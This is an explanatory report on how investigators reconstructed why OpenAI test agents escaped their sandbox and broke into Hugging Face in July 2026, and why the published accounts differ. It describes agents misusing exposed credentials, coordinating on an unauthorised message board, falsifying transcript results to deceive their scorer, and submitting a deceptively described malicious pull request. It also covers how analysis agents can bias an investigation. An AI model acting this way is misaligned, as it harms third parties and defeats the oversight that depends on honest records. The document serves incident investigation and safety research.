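# Inferring why AI agents acted from incident logs, and why investigators disagree

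## What is agreed about the Hugging Face attack, and what "why" can mean

When an AI system causes harm while working on its own, investigators try to establish what it did and why. Computer records can often settle what happened, sometimes to the minute. Investigators have to infer the reasons, and they can reach different conclusions from the same records. The reasons affect who gets blamed and which fixes would prevent a repeat.

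The best documented case so far is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking skill escaped its closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI has acknowledged this, and Hugging Face has traced it through its own servers. Published accounts disagree about why the agents did it. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken in to get solutions to the test they were taking. Five weeks later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents had mostly wanted to find out how the test's scoring worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood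 Research, an AI safety group.

### The test and its records

An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a browser. The model writes an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues from there, without a person directing each step. Many agents can be copies of one model and still have separate tasks, memories and records. OpenAI ran each agent in this case in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it from reaching the internet or the other agents. Some of the agents ran for days.

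The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) for hacking. In each task, the agent gets target software with a known vulnerability and must exploit that vulnerability to break in. The agent proves success by submitting a flag, which is data it should only be able to reach by defeating the target's protection. An automated program, the scorer, then decides whether the agent has passed. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. For example, one agent had to use a bug whose output the program threw away, so the bug could never lead to the flag.

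Such a run leaves two kinds of record. A transcript contains one agent's instructions, its actions, the results it received, and its written reasoning (also called chain of thought), the text a model produces for itself before it acts or answers. An activity log is a list, recorded by a computer system, of actions such as commands, requests and logins, with their times. It usually contains none of the agent's reasoning.

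At first, Hugging Face had only an activity log of more than 17,000 recorded events, which it used for its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). From the log, the company reconstructed a timeline and listed the credentials the intruder had touched, but it could not tell which model was behind the attack or who was running it. *Security incident disclosure* offered no motive, but it described separating real damage from "decoy activity". Because a decoy is meant to mislead, sorting events this way involved a guess about purpose.

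### The sequence of events

Two months before the attack, OpenAI's agents in training had access to Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on this server asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own, and the server became an unauthorised message board. By 26 May agents were also using it to reach the internet. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Willison (2026) uses the video of an OpenAI talk to date the start of training for a new, "highly persistent" model to 11 June. That model therefore trained while the board was in use.

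On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server, and late on 4 July the volume of their activity took it offline. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which wiped the messages, and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The public depends on OpenAI's own investigation for this early history, because Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

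The new round of ExploitGym launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, the agent with the useless bug posted a request for help in a place on the rebuilt server where other agents could read it. That place became the main message board, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 9 July, agents took control of a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running on the open internet, and used it from then on as a base outside OpenAI. At about 09:40 UTC on 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them on the board.

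The intrusion itself ran from 11 to 13 July. Early on the 11th an agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server return private files, and soon after 16:00 another was running its own commands there. By OpenAI's count, the agents went on to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that handle datasets), and they downloaded four private code repositories. Around 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the chief coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them but could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the rest on the 13th.

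Neither company knew at that point whose agents they were. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network. The files it recovered included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face about them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

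Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that used the main board between 8 and 13 July. These agents left over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board took part. But the agents on the board were a small, non-random minority of those OpenAI had launched. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its findings, reports that none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Any account of why "the agents" attacked is therefore mostly about agents stuck on tasks they had little or no chance of solving as intended.

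Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things, and did not intend to release it. Wijk and colleagues call it HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model", and OpenAI calls it Internal Model 1. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test. A search for use of the board found 1,196 transcripts, and Sol produced 122 of them, about a tenth, which is a larger share than it had in the attack.

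### Who has reported, and from what

Hugging Face followed its first notice with a much longer technical document. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted its release on 28 July, while noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates it to 27 July. Schneier (2026) reprints its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. By the time the document came out, Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' logs from the sandbox on Modal and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions.

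| Date (2026) | Who reported | Form | Main records behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | First disclosure, attacker unknown | Its own activity logs |
| 21 July | OpenAI | First admission, with updates on 28 and 29 July | Preliminary internal review |
| 27 July | Hugging Face, excerpted by Schneier | Technical timeline | Its own logs, plus agents' logs from the Modal sandbox |
| 5 August | OpenAI, summarised by Willison | Talk at Black Hat, a security conference | Internal investigation |
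| 26 August | OpenAI | Technical report and summary post | Transcripts from the test and from earlier training |
| 26 August | Wijk and colleagues | METR and Redwood Research report | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board |

These six accounts draw on one another. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, as Fortune (2026) reported at the time. OpenAI's own August report draws in part on the METR and Redwood investigation. Wijk and colleagues in turn took some technical details of the break-in from the two companies' timelines. When all six accounts give the same hour for an event, that hour may come from a single observation. Agreement between records kept on different machines counts for most. On 20 July, for instance, Hugging Face told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package server.

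### Where the facts differ

The reports do not always agree on plain facts. The clearest case is the number of credentials an agent found on 10 July, though this number does not affect any conclusion about motive. OpenAI says the agent found 14 at 09:41 UTC, all with permission to write to Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues say the same agent found "two working credentials" at around 09:40. Both quote the same passage of the agent's reasoning, which contains the words "multiple accounts" but no number. OpenAI writes that the agent validated all 14, so a difference between credentials found and credentials tested does not obviously explain the gap. An error is quite possible, since Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents for much of their reading and warn that some mistakes probably got through.

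The reports also give start times seven hours apart for the board of 8 July. OpenAI puts the first write at 16:01 UTC, while Wijk and colleagues put the founding of the main board at 23:00. The two times are probably consistent, because Wijk and colleagues add that the founding agent had discovered how to create entries on the server, and had made some as experiments, about seven hours before it posted anything meant for a reader. OpenAI seems to have dated the earliest entry, and Wijk and colleagues the earliest message. An earlier, less popular board elsewhere on the same server makes the first message even harder to identify.

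The number of impossible tasks is less clear. Wijk and colleagues cite an ExploitGym estimate that the intended route fails for 30 to 40% of targets, which would be about 270 to 360 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI reports 198 tasks without a single correct answer, well below that range. Both figures can be right if models sometimes obtained a correct flag by a route the designers did not intend, since OpenAI's scorer would have accepted such a flag.

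A mismatch over log tampering matters far more for inferring motives than the one over the number of credentials, because the transcripts are the main evidence. OpenAI writes that the agents sometimes tried to tamper with their logs, but that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, in which an agent had falsified the recorded result of an action. The cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI had not observed these cases, or if its graders and monitors read a different log from the transcripts it handed over.

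Finally, the reports differ on how many agents were involved. Hugging Face's timeline, in the summary that Schneier reprints, refers throughout to "the agent" and describes the whole intrusion as, "from the agent’s point of view, an attempt to cheat the evaluation". The singular is understandable, because the commands arrived through one hijacked sandbox, but it also suggests a single motive. The transcripts show about 700 agents, which joined at different times, and some of them had instructions from other agents.

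### Five questions inside "why"

Some of the disagreement about reasons arises because "why" can mean at least five different things. On 10 July, for example, an agent known on the board as 38148c searched the internet for Hugging Face credentials, found some that worked, and posted them for the other agents. A question about why it did that could have any of these meanings.

"Why" can mean the agent's immediate aim, meaning what it was trying to get by that particular action. The record shows this fairly well. A day earlier, the agent that founded the board had noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The founder asked the board whether anyone had a login, and 38148c later took up the search. So 38148c was trying to get credentials that would open restricted data, and to pass them on.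 When it found them, its reasoning included "Need immediately report to MARB". MARB was apparently the agent that had given it the job.

The agent's underlying motive is the more general goal, or trained tendency, that made the login worth having. The login was a means of opening datasets, and the datasets were a means to something else. Getting the login would look the same whether the agent wanted solutions, wanted to study the scorer, or simply wanted to be useful to the group, because it would have needed the login in each case.

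An answer to "why" can also describe what the agents believed. (Investigators use "believed" loosely, to mean that an agent's reasoning asserts something and its actions fit it, with no claim about whether the agent has experiences.) Within hours of the board's founding, its members had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, but they did not think this would be enough. Some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag and would fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Wijk and colleagues point out that the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. "Because they thought the flag alone would fail" is therefore a true answer, even though the agents' belief was mistaken.

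The question of how training produced the tendency is about the model, and 38148c was one of many copies of it. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed systems they should not have been in and shared data with one another without permission, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The use of exposed credentials also had a precedent. On 13 May, an agent in an earlier training run used an exposed Hugging Face token to look for a missing file. This kind of explanation covers why such behaviour was likely across thousands of runs, but it need not correspond to anything in the reasoning of the agent that posted the credentials.

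The last question is which human decisions allowed the action. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off and connected the agents to a shared server. On 27 June its responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI restarted the evaluations after the outage in July. These decisions help explain how an agent came to be searching the internet for other people's passwords on 10 July, but not what it was trying to achieve.

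The five answers can all be true together, and each points to something different that someone could have changed. If OpenAI had told the agents how its scorer really worked, they would have had much less reason to hunt for credentials, but their trained tendency to probe would have remained. If OpenAI had kept the evaluations paused after 6 July, this attack would not have happened, but the model would have been no different. So an account that blames training need not contradict one that blames management. OpenAI's statement of 21 July and the findings of Wijk and colleagues do conflict, because both are claims about what the agents hoped to find on Hugging Face's servers.

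## How investigators turn logs into an account of purpose

Wijk and colleagues had to infer what the agents hoped to find, because nobody can look that up in a log. They did this in six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They had to use judgement in choosing transcripts, putting the actions in order, working out who wrote which message, searching for particular kinds of behaviour, and picking passages to quote. They published their method with a long list of its failures, so readers can see where those judgements came in.

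### Choosing the transcripts

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and finished with about 1,300.

| Transcripts | When they received them | How OpenAI selected them | Estimated share of relevant activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80 | Start of the first visit | Search for signs of intrusion | No estimate |
| About 285 (including the 80) | During the first visit | Search for signs of intrusion | Roughly 30% |
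| About 1,300 (including the 285) | Third visit | Search for use of the message board, added to the earlier set | A bit over 90% |

OpenAI assembled the 285 by looking for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain, the sandbox on Modal, or the vulnerabilities the agents had used. This is a sensible way to reconstruct a break-in, but it is less suited to finding out why agents joined one, because it presumably favours agents deep in the attack over agents that read the same messages and did something else. Explaining why only some agents joined requires examining both groups.

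The investigators estimated how much their transcripts left out by trying to trace messages on the message board to the agents that wrote them. On the second visit they drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to any of the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated this with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of those. Allowing for matches the search had missed, this put the coverage at roughly 30%. In the draft they submitted on 7 August, Wijk and colleagues warned that they could be missing important events.

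For the third visit, OpenAI supplied the 1,196 transcripts that its simple text search for use of the board had found. The search did not depend on anyone judging whether a transcript looked like part of an attack, so the new set also included the roughly 500 agents that had used the board without joining the attack. It still left out every agent that never used the board. The two coverage figures also measure slightly different things, since the 30% refers to messages about the attack and the 90% to all activity on the board from 7 to 13 July.

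The investigators also had to sort the copy of the board. The part of the server the agents used held about 20 million entries, and the investigators worked with the 1.2 million that began with "zz", a prefix the agents put on their messages. They also examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher, and it did not look like deliberate communication. Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. The investigators identified about 63,000 messages and nearly 6,000 files, decoded 4,489 of the files, and opened far fewer. The agents used files for anything long, including the notes that the board's founder handed to its successor, so some of their fullest explanations to one another may be in the part of the evidence that investigators have read least.

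### Putting the actions in order

An agent that broke into a server after reading a request to do so may have been following the request, but one that broke in before reading it must have had some other reason. The transcripts came with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available.

The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for instance because it ran a command that printed the date. Between two clock readings they spaced the entries evenly. If the readings were *t*₁ and *t*₂, with *n* steps from one to the other, step *k* got the time

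*t* = *t*₁ + (*k*/*n*)(*t*₂ − *t*₁).

Suppose an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again at 14:20, forty steps later. Spacing the steps evenly would put the tenth at 14:05, even if one of the first ten was a command that took 15 minutes to run.

The investigators tested the method by hiding a known clock reading and predicting it from the readings around it. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of predictions fell within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. But clock readings tend to cluster, so most trials took place where the method works best. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were correct to within a few minutes. Wijk and colleagues expect some errors of several hours near the beginnings and ends of transcripts and wherever readings are sparse.

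This is good enough to establish that hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face on 11 July after one of them had posted a working method, but not always to establish which of two agents copied the other. For example, three agents seem to have falsified a result in their own transcripts shortly before another agent announced a way of doing so and made it popular. Wijk and colleagues treat these as independent discoveries but add that the estimated times may be wrong. If several copies of one model discovered the trick independently, the tendency probably lies in the model, but if they copied it from one agent, the message board was largely responsible for its spread.

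An agent's written reasoning can sometimes settle whether it copied another agent when timestamps can't. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later another agent created an inbox. The investigators think the second agent had the idea independently, because it reasoned that inboxes were not yet the custom and that it might introduce them.

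### Matching messages to their authors

The messages are hard to understand on their own. The first one on the main board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Only the transcript of the agent that wrote it shows that "no consumer" referred to the useless bug in that agent's task.

During their first two visits, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a phase in one of the agents' large joint projects. The third set of transcripts showed who had written and read the messages, and from these the investigators learned that it was an agent's name. The founder of the board had named itself after its task, which was to attack a program with "PhaseOne" in its title. A later agent with the same task and a larger budget called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction). The mistake affected how the investigators explained other agents' actions, because what looked like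 a staged plan shared by the agents was one agent giving work to others. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

To check the final set of transcripts, the investigators drew another 100 messages. They had an analysis agent, meaning an AI agent that reads and classifies transcripts for investigators, search for the action that had written each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found the likely author but not the action, and for one it found no author at all. Some of the six dated from after the author's transcript broke off. Two came from a stretch of work that a reset of the agent's virtual computer had wiped, and the agent that wrote them later noticed messages of its own that it did not remember sending. (The published breakdown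 adds up to 101, perhaps because one message sent by a script appears in two rows.)

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 is fairly small, and by a standard formula, 93 matches are compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%. The result is consistent with a separate estimate that resets wiped 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

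Tracing also guards against false names, because any agent could post under any handle. On 13 July one agent admitted on the board that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it had not intended. At least 19 agents then began signing messages cryptographically and sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators were at first unsure whether a handle always meant the same agent, but became more confident once they could trace almost any message to the action behind it.

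Investigators without transcripts can seldom trace an action to its author. Transluce, a non-profit research group, documents agent activity on the public internet in its series *Incident Investigations*. In a case from October 2026, two automated workflows tried to answer a question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by using public web services to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. One of them split its code across 42 web addresses. Transluce could infer the immediate aim from this activity, but it lists both the model and its operator as unknown.

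### Searching for kinds of behaviour

The 1,300 transcripts were much too long for people to read. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied for free.

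The investigators' main tool was the classifier sweep, a search in which a model reads every transcript and marks the passages that show a given behaviour. Sol went through the transcripts in sections and listed the most relevant entries in each. It explained what was happening in each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5, on a scale the investigators had drawn up with help from AI. Another analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to some transcripts for context, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators worked from these write-ups and checked what they could.

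The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set. Some looked for fairly plain actions, such as attacking Hugging Face, communicating away from the main board, or deleting messages. Others looked for behaviours closer to motives, which required more interpretation by the model, such as helping other agents without any benefit to one's own task, trying to deceive people, or considering whether to alert someone. They did not have time to use much of the analysis from three sweeps, which covered joint projects, team structures and the evasion of automated security checks.

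The wording of a sweep can greatly change its result. Sol found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Both figures can be right, because "interest" can mean anything from mentioning an idea once and dropping it to spending a day on it.

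Rare behaviour raises a similar problem. The sweep for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten hits, and after checking them the investigators judged that between three and six were real. They presumably gave a range because it is unclear whether a passing remark about reporting something counts as considering it. None of the agents alerted anyone, so this uncertainty does not affect the conclusion about what they did.

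One important finding reported by Wijk and colleagues is that agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended. They base this on classifiers run over only 10 to 30 transcripts, apparently drawn from the 285 that OpenAI had picked for signs of intrusion. Quotations from several runs support the finding, but such a sample cannot show how common this recognition was among all the agents on the board.

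The investigators also had a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sort messages by project into 56 categories that an analysis agent had devised. Terra was very unreliable at telling attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two. Their charts therefore show how much of the traffic concerned deceiving the scoring process, but not how the agents divided their effort between the two immediate aims.

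### Errors and bias in the analysis agents

Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. When the investigators asked an agent to look for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up when checked. The analysis agents also produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which often buried the most important findings, so checking them was slow. In earlier work, METR had found agents similarly unreliable at this kind of analysis.

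Better instructions helped somewhat, but Wijk and colleagues still believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say that without the agents, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

For questions of motive, bias is a bigger danger than random error. Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. An agent that breaks into a server may describe this in its reasoning as research that will help its peers. If the summary repeats that description, investigators may mistake the agent's justification for a finding. Wijk and colleagues worry that their examples may describe deception too charitably and make the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

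A dispute over a pull request, a proposed code change, shows how this can happen. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to submit a malicious draft pull request to a private Hugging Face repository, describing it as temporary network diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive, and Wijk and colleagues call its account substantially misleading. They asked another analysis agent to review the case, and it replied that the first account may have *overstated* how concerning the behaviour was. It pointed out that the other agents on the board had approved the pull request, and said that the agent that submitted it may have believed the repository's owner had too. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless chose this pull request for a public summary of their findings, as representative of the most severe deception of humans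 they had found.

The dispute is about what the agent believed and whom it meant to mislead, not about what it submitted or how it described it. Approval from the board seems a weak defence, because the other agents had no authority over Hugging Face's code, and a false description is still false if other agents approve it. It would matter more if the agent believed the owner had agreed. That should be possible to check, since the agent would need to have got the idea from something it had read, and the transcript might contain it. The investigators cite no such passage, and they quote no reasoning in which the agent says it chose the description to mislead people. They write that the wording "seemed" chosen to look innocuous, which is a plausible inference from the difference between what the change did and how the agent described it.

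The charitable reading is sometimes better. Another agent reasoned that a different way of loading some code would be "less suspicious", which sounds like a plan to get past a human reviewer. An analysis agent objected that the surrounding passage was about an automated check that had been rejecting malicious-looking content. If so, the first agent was trying to evade software, and the word "suspicious" is poor evidence that it was thinking about human reviewers.

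Some of the attacking agents had also run on Sol, so Wijk and colleagues were using Sol to interpret an incident in which copies of it had taken part. They point out that Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and that reading about this might have made collusion more salient to it. They saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis, but are not confident that they would have noticed. A second opinion from another copy helps little, because copies of a model are likely to share its biases. In the pull request case, the second opinion was more lenient than the first. Terra belongs to the same GPT-5.6 family, so agreement between Sol and Terra would not be strong evidence either. An unrelated model would have provided a better test, though it could have had its own biases.

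### What falsified records do to the evidence

The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified results in about 7% of the transcripts. An earlier sweep for deception had missed this. The sweep they then designed to find falsified results still missed several cases, including one by the founder of the board, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

The damage to the evidence is uneven. In an affected transcript, an entry showing that a command ran and returned a certain result no longer proves that it did. The agents do not seem to have altered their written reasoning. A sweep for agents that planned to manipulate it found none, and the preparations for the falsified results remained visible in the transcripts. On the question of why agents falsified results, these transcripts are in fact quite informative. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents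 wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer and did not mention fooling people. (How far anyone can trust what an agent writes in its reasoning is a separate problem.)

An investigator can sometimes check a doubtful entry against another record of the same event, kept where the agent had no access. If a transcript shows a download from Hugging Face, that company's server logs may show it too. An event that happened only inside an agent's sandbox may have no second record.

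Every known case was a small test, but clumsy falsifications are the easiest to find, so the agents may also have produced better ones that went undetected. Wijk and colleagues answer that these tests were far less sophisticated than a falsification that erases its own traces, and that agents that had progressed from one to the other would probably have left some attempts of intermediate quality. The investigators looked for such attempts and found none. This argument is reasonable for the period up to 13 July.

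The argument is weaker for what came later. OpenAI reports that by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster running the package server, and OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. Agents could therefore have edited or deleted old messages before anyone saved them. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do so and the observed attempts to delete messages had failed, but they cannot rule it out.

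### Choosing quotations and telling the story

The private version of the METR and Redwood report contained over 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so many of the others appear there as paraphrases. The reasoning is full of abbreviations and half-sentences, and a paraphrase can easily make an ambiguous line look clear. The investigators put paraphrases in curly brackets and added angle brackets where they were unsure of the meaning. They left out one passage because they doubted they had understood it. Even so, a reader judging an agent's motive from a paraphrase has to rely on the investigators' interpretation.

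The arrangement of quotations matters too. The report opens with a diagram of an agent that finds the message board and joins the attack, illustrated with three passages of reasoning that, according to the caption, come from three different agents. The sequence may well be typical, but it does not show that any single agent moved from the first thought to the last.

Some of the most striking stories rest on incomplete records. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to run an experiment for the group that would almost certainly make it fail its own task. It tried to delay, another agent pressed it to keep its word, and it reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go". Wijk and colleagues explain in footnotes that they added the episode after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer consult the transcript, that their analysis agent's notes left it unclear whether the experiment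 took place, and that they pieced together the other agent's message from two fragments. The episode is good evidence that the agent reasoned about loyalty to the group, but weaker evidence that it acted on that reasoning.

Summaries also tend to leave out a report's qualifications. The full report says its sweeps cannot rule out much stronger examples of agents deceiving humans. The public summary by Wijk and colleagues says only that agents "rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", and that a sweep had looked for this. It also says the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. That ranking comes from labels that analysis agents attached to 100 transcripts, and the full report warns that the investigators did not have time to inspect them in detail.

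## What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

People who have studied the attack give four main explanations of what the agents were after. The agents may have wanted solutions to their test tasks, wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, been helping or obeying other agents, or been collecting access that might be useful later. Most people hold more than one of these views, and the METR and Redwood report contains evidence for all four.

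The answers point to different remedies. If the agents broke in to steal solutions, keeping solutions out of their reach would remove their reason to break in. That would help much less if the agents wanted to deceive whatever grades them, because every test has some kind of grader.

### Solutions to the tasks

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the models had attacked "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database" and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". It called its findings preliminary, but wrote that all the evidence supported this explanation. OpenAI kept the main idea in its technical report five weeks later, writing that agents in several test runs had guessed that the site might hold "solutions relevant to their assigned evaluation tasks" as well as models and datasets.

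The agents' actions fit this quite well. On 8 July, before any of them had found the credentials they would use in the attack, they tried to fetch material related to their tasks from Hugging Face. Later that day they asked on the message board for public material about the test exercises. On 9 July an agent looking for ExploitGym solutions came across the Modal sandbox, which was running the related benchmark CyberGym. According to OpenAI's summary post, the agent took control of the sandbox and searched it, hoping that an earlier run had solved the agent's task. The private data that agents later copied from Hugging Face included a 16 MB CyberGym archive and a 731 MB CyberGym file.

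Reasoning published in August indicates that at least some of the agents understood they were cheating. It was not yet public on 29 July, when Fortune suggested that they had not understood, describing the AI as "just completing a task". One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", but went on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was a permitted part of the test.

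The bigger difficulty for OpenAI's July account is that most of the agents already had the answers, if "answer" means the flag.

### How the scorer worked

ExploitGym's software calculates each flag from information about the task. Within an hour of the main board's founding, an agent called c03220 posted that agents could probably repeat the calculation. An agent called V8SAME later extracted the real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. Wijk and colleagues write in their public summary that all this took less than four hours. V8SAME confirmed the match early on 9 July, about 30 hours before 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials and about two days before the break-in.

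But the agents on the board expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained this way. According to the ExploitGym paper and its public code, an agent passes only if it submits the right flag and used the intended vulnerability to get it. One message on the board read "PAPER SAYS FLAG CAPTURE NECESSARY NOT SUFFICIENT". The agents imagined a model that would read each transcript, find where the flag first appeared, and decide whether the agent had reached it honestly. They called such a scorer "causal".

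Once an agent had calculated its flag, the flag stayed in its transcript, so given this belief, even a genuine success later would look like cheating. Agents called themselves "poisoned" once this had happened, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks. A poisoned agent needed to make it look as though it had used the intended vulnerability and to get rid of the evidence that it had seen the flag too early.

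PHASEONE[big], the agent that took over much of the organising from the board's founder, was itself poisoned. It assigned agents to three approaches: replacing the target software with an easier version, tampering with transcripts and logs, and interfering with the grading process. Wijk and colleagues believe such work made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began.

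Hugging Face looked useful for this work because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs that could show what the scorer checked. Some agents also thought that part of the scorer might run on Hugging Face or be reachable through it. PHASEONE[big] also hoped that Hugging Face's infrastructure might supply the target software, because agents that controlled the infrastructure could then swap in the easier versions they had built. PHASEONE[big] thought this was unlikely but sent agents to check, and they found no connection.

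OpenAI's scorer did not actually check how an agent got its flag. The company's summary post calls the whole effort a "failed metagame", where metagaming means reasoning about how one will be graded instead of about the task. The agents' mistake was understandable, because the paper described a real check and, according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' instructions also claimed that an agent using any other approach would fail.

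After the August reports, most press accounts adopted this explanation. Platformer's writer corrected his earlier belief that the agents had wanted an answer key. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* describes a break-in to conceal a cheat that the agents "had already pulled off". This is nearly right, but most of the agents had not yet succeeded in cheating. They had flags that they thought would fail, and wanted to know what the scorer would look at. All these articles rely on the METR and Redwood investigation, so they add no independent support for its conclusion.

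OpenAI's position in August was less clear. Its technical report still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. The summary post, published the same day, calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident, but also says that most agents already had their flags and that many kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the scorer.

These statements fit together better if "solution" means a working exploit, the sequence of steps that captures the flag through the intended vulnerability. An agent could have its flag but no exploit, and the imagined scorer would check for an exploit. Copying one from another agent's transcript would then be a sensible way to pass.

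But this only works for some agents. Many were very confident that their task was impossible, and if it was, there was no exploit to steal. A poisoned agent would have expected to fail even with a real exploit. Stolen exploits were most useful to agents that had not seen their flag and had a task that was hard but possible. Comparing the motives of poisoned agents with those of the rest would be a good test of how much solutions mattered, but Wijk and colleagues do not report this comparison.

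### The reasons given by 100 agents

The only published figures on motive cover the 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. Wijk and colleagues had analysis agents read these agents' transcripts and tag every reason they expressed for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Source code of the scorer, information about it, or direct access to it | 97 |
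| A solution, or other agents' transcripts from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers, empowering the group, or reciprocity | 21 |

The 100 agents had 367 tags in total, so the average agent had between three and four reasons. The top two tags applied to 97 and 89 agents, which adds up to 186, so at least 86 agents must have had both. By the same arithmetic, at least 52 had all of the top three. The table therefore shows which reasons were common, but it shows little about which mattered most to an agent that had several.

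An analysis agent picked one primary motive for each transcript. It judged that around 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its source code, and that roughly 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. Wijk and colleagues base their view that the attack was mainly about the scorer partly on this split.

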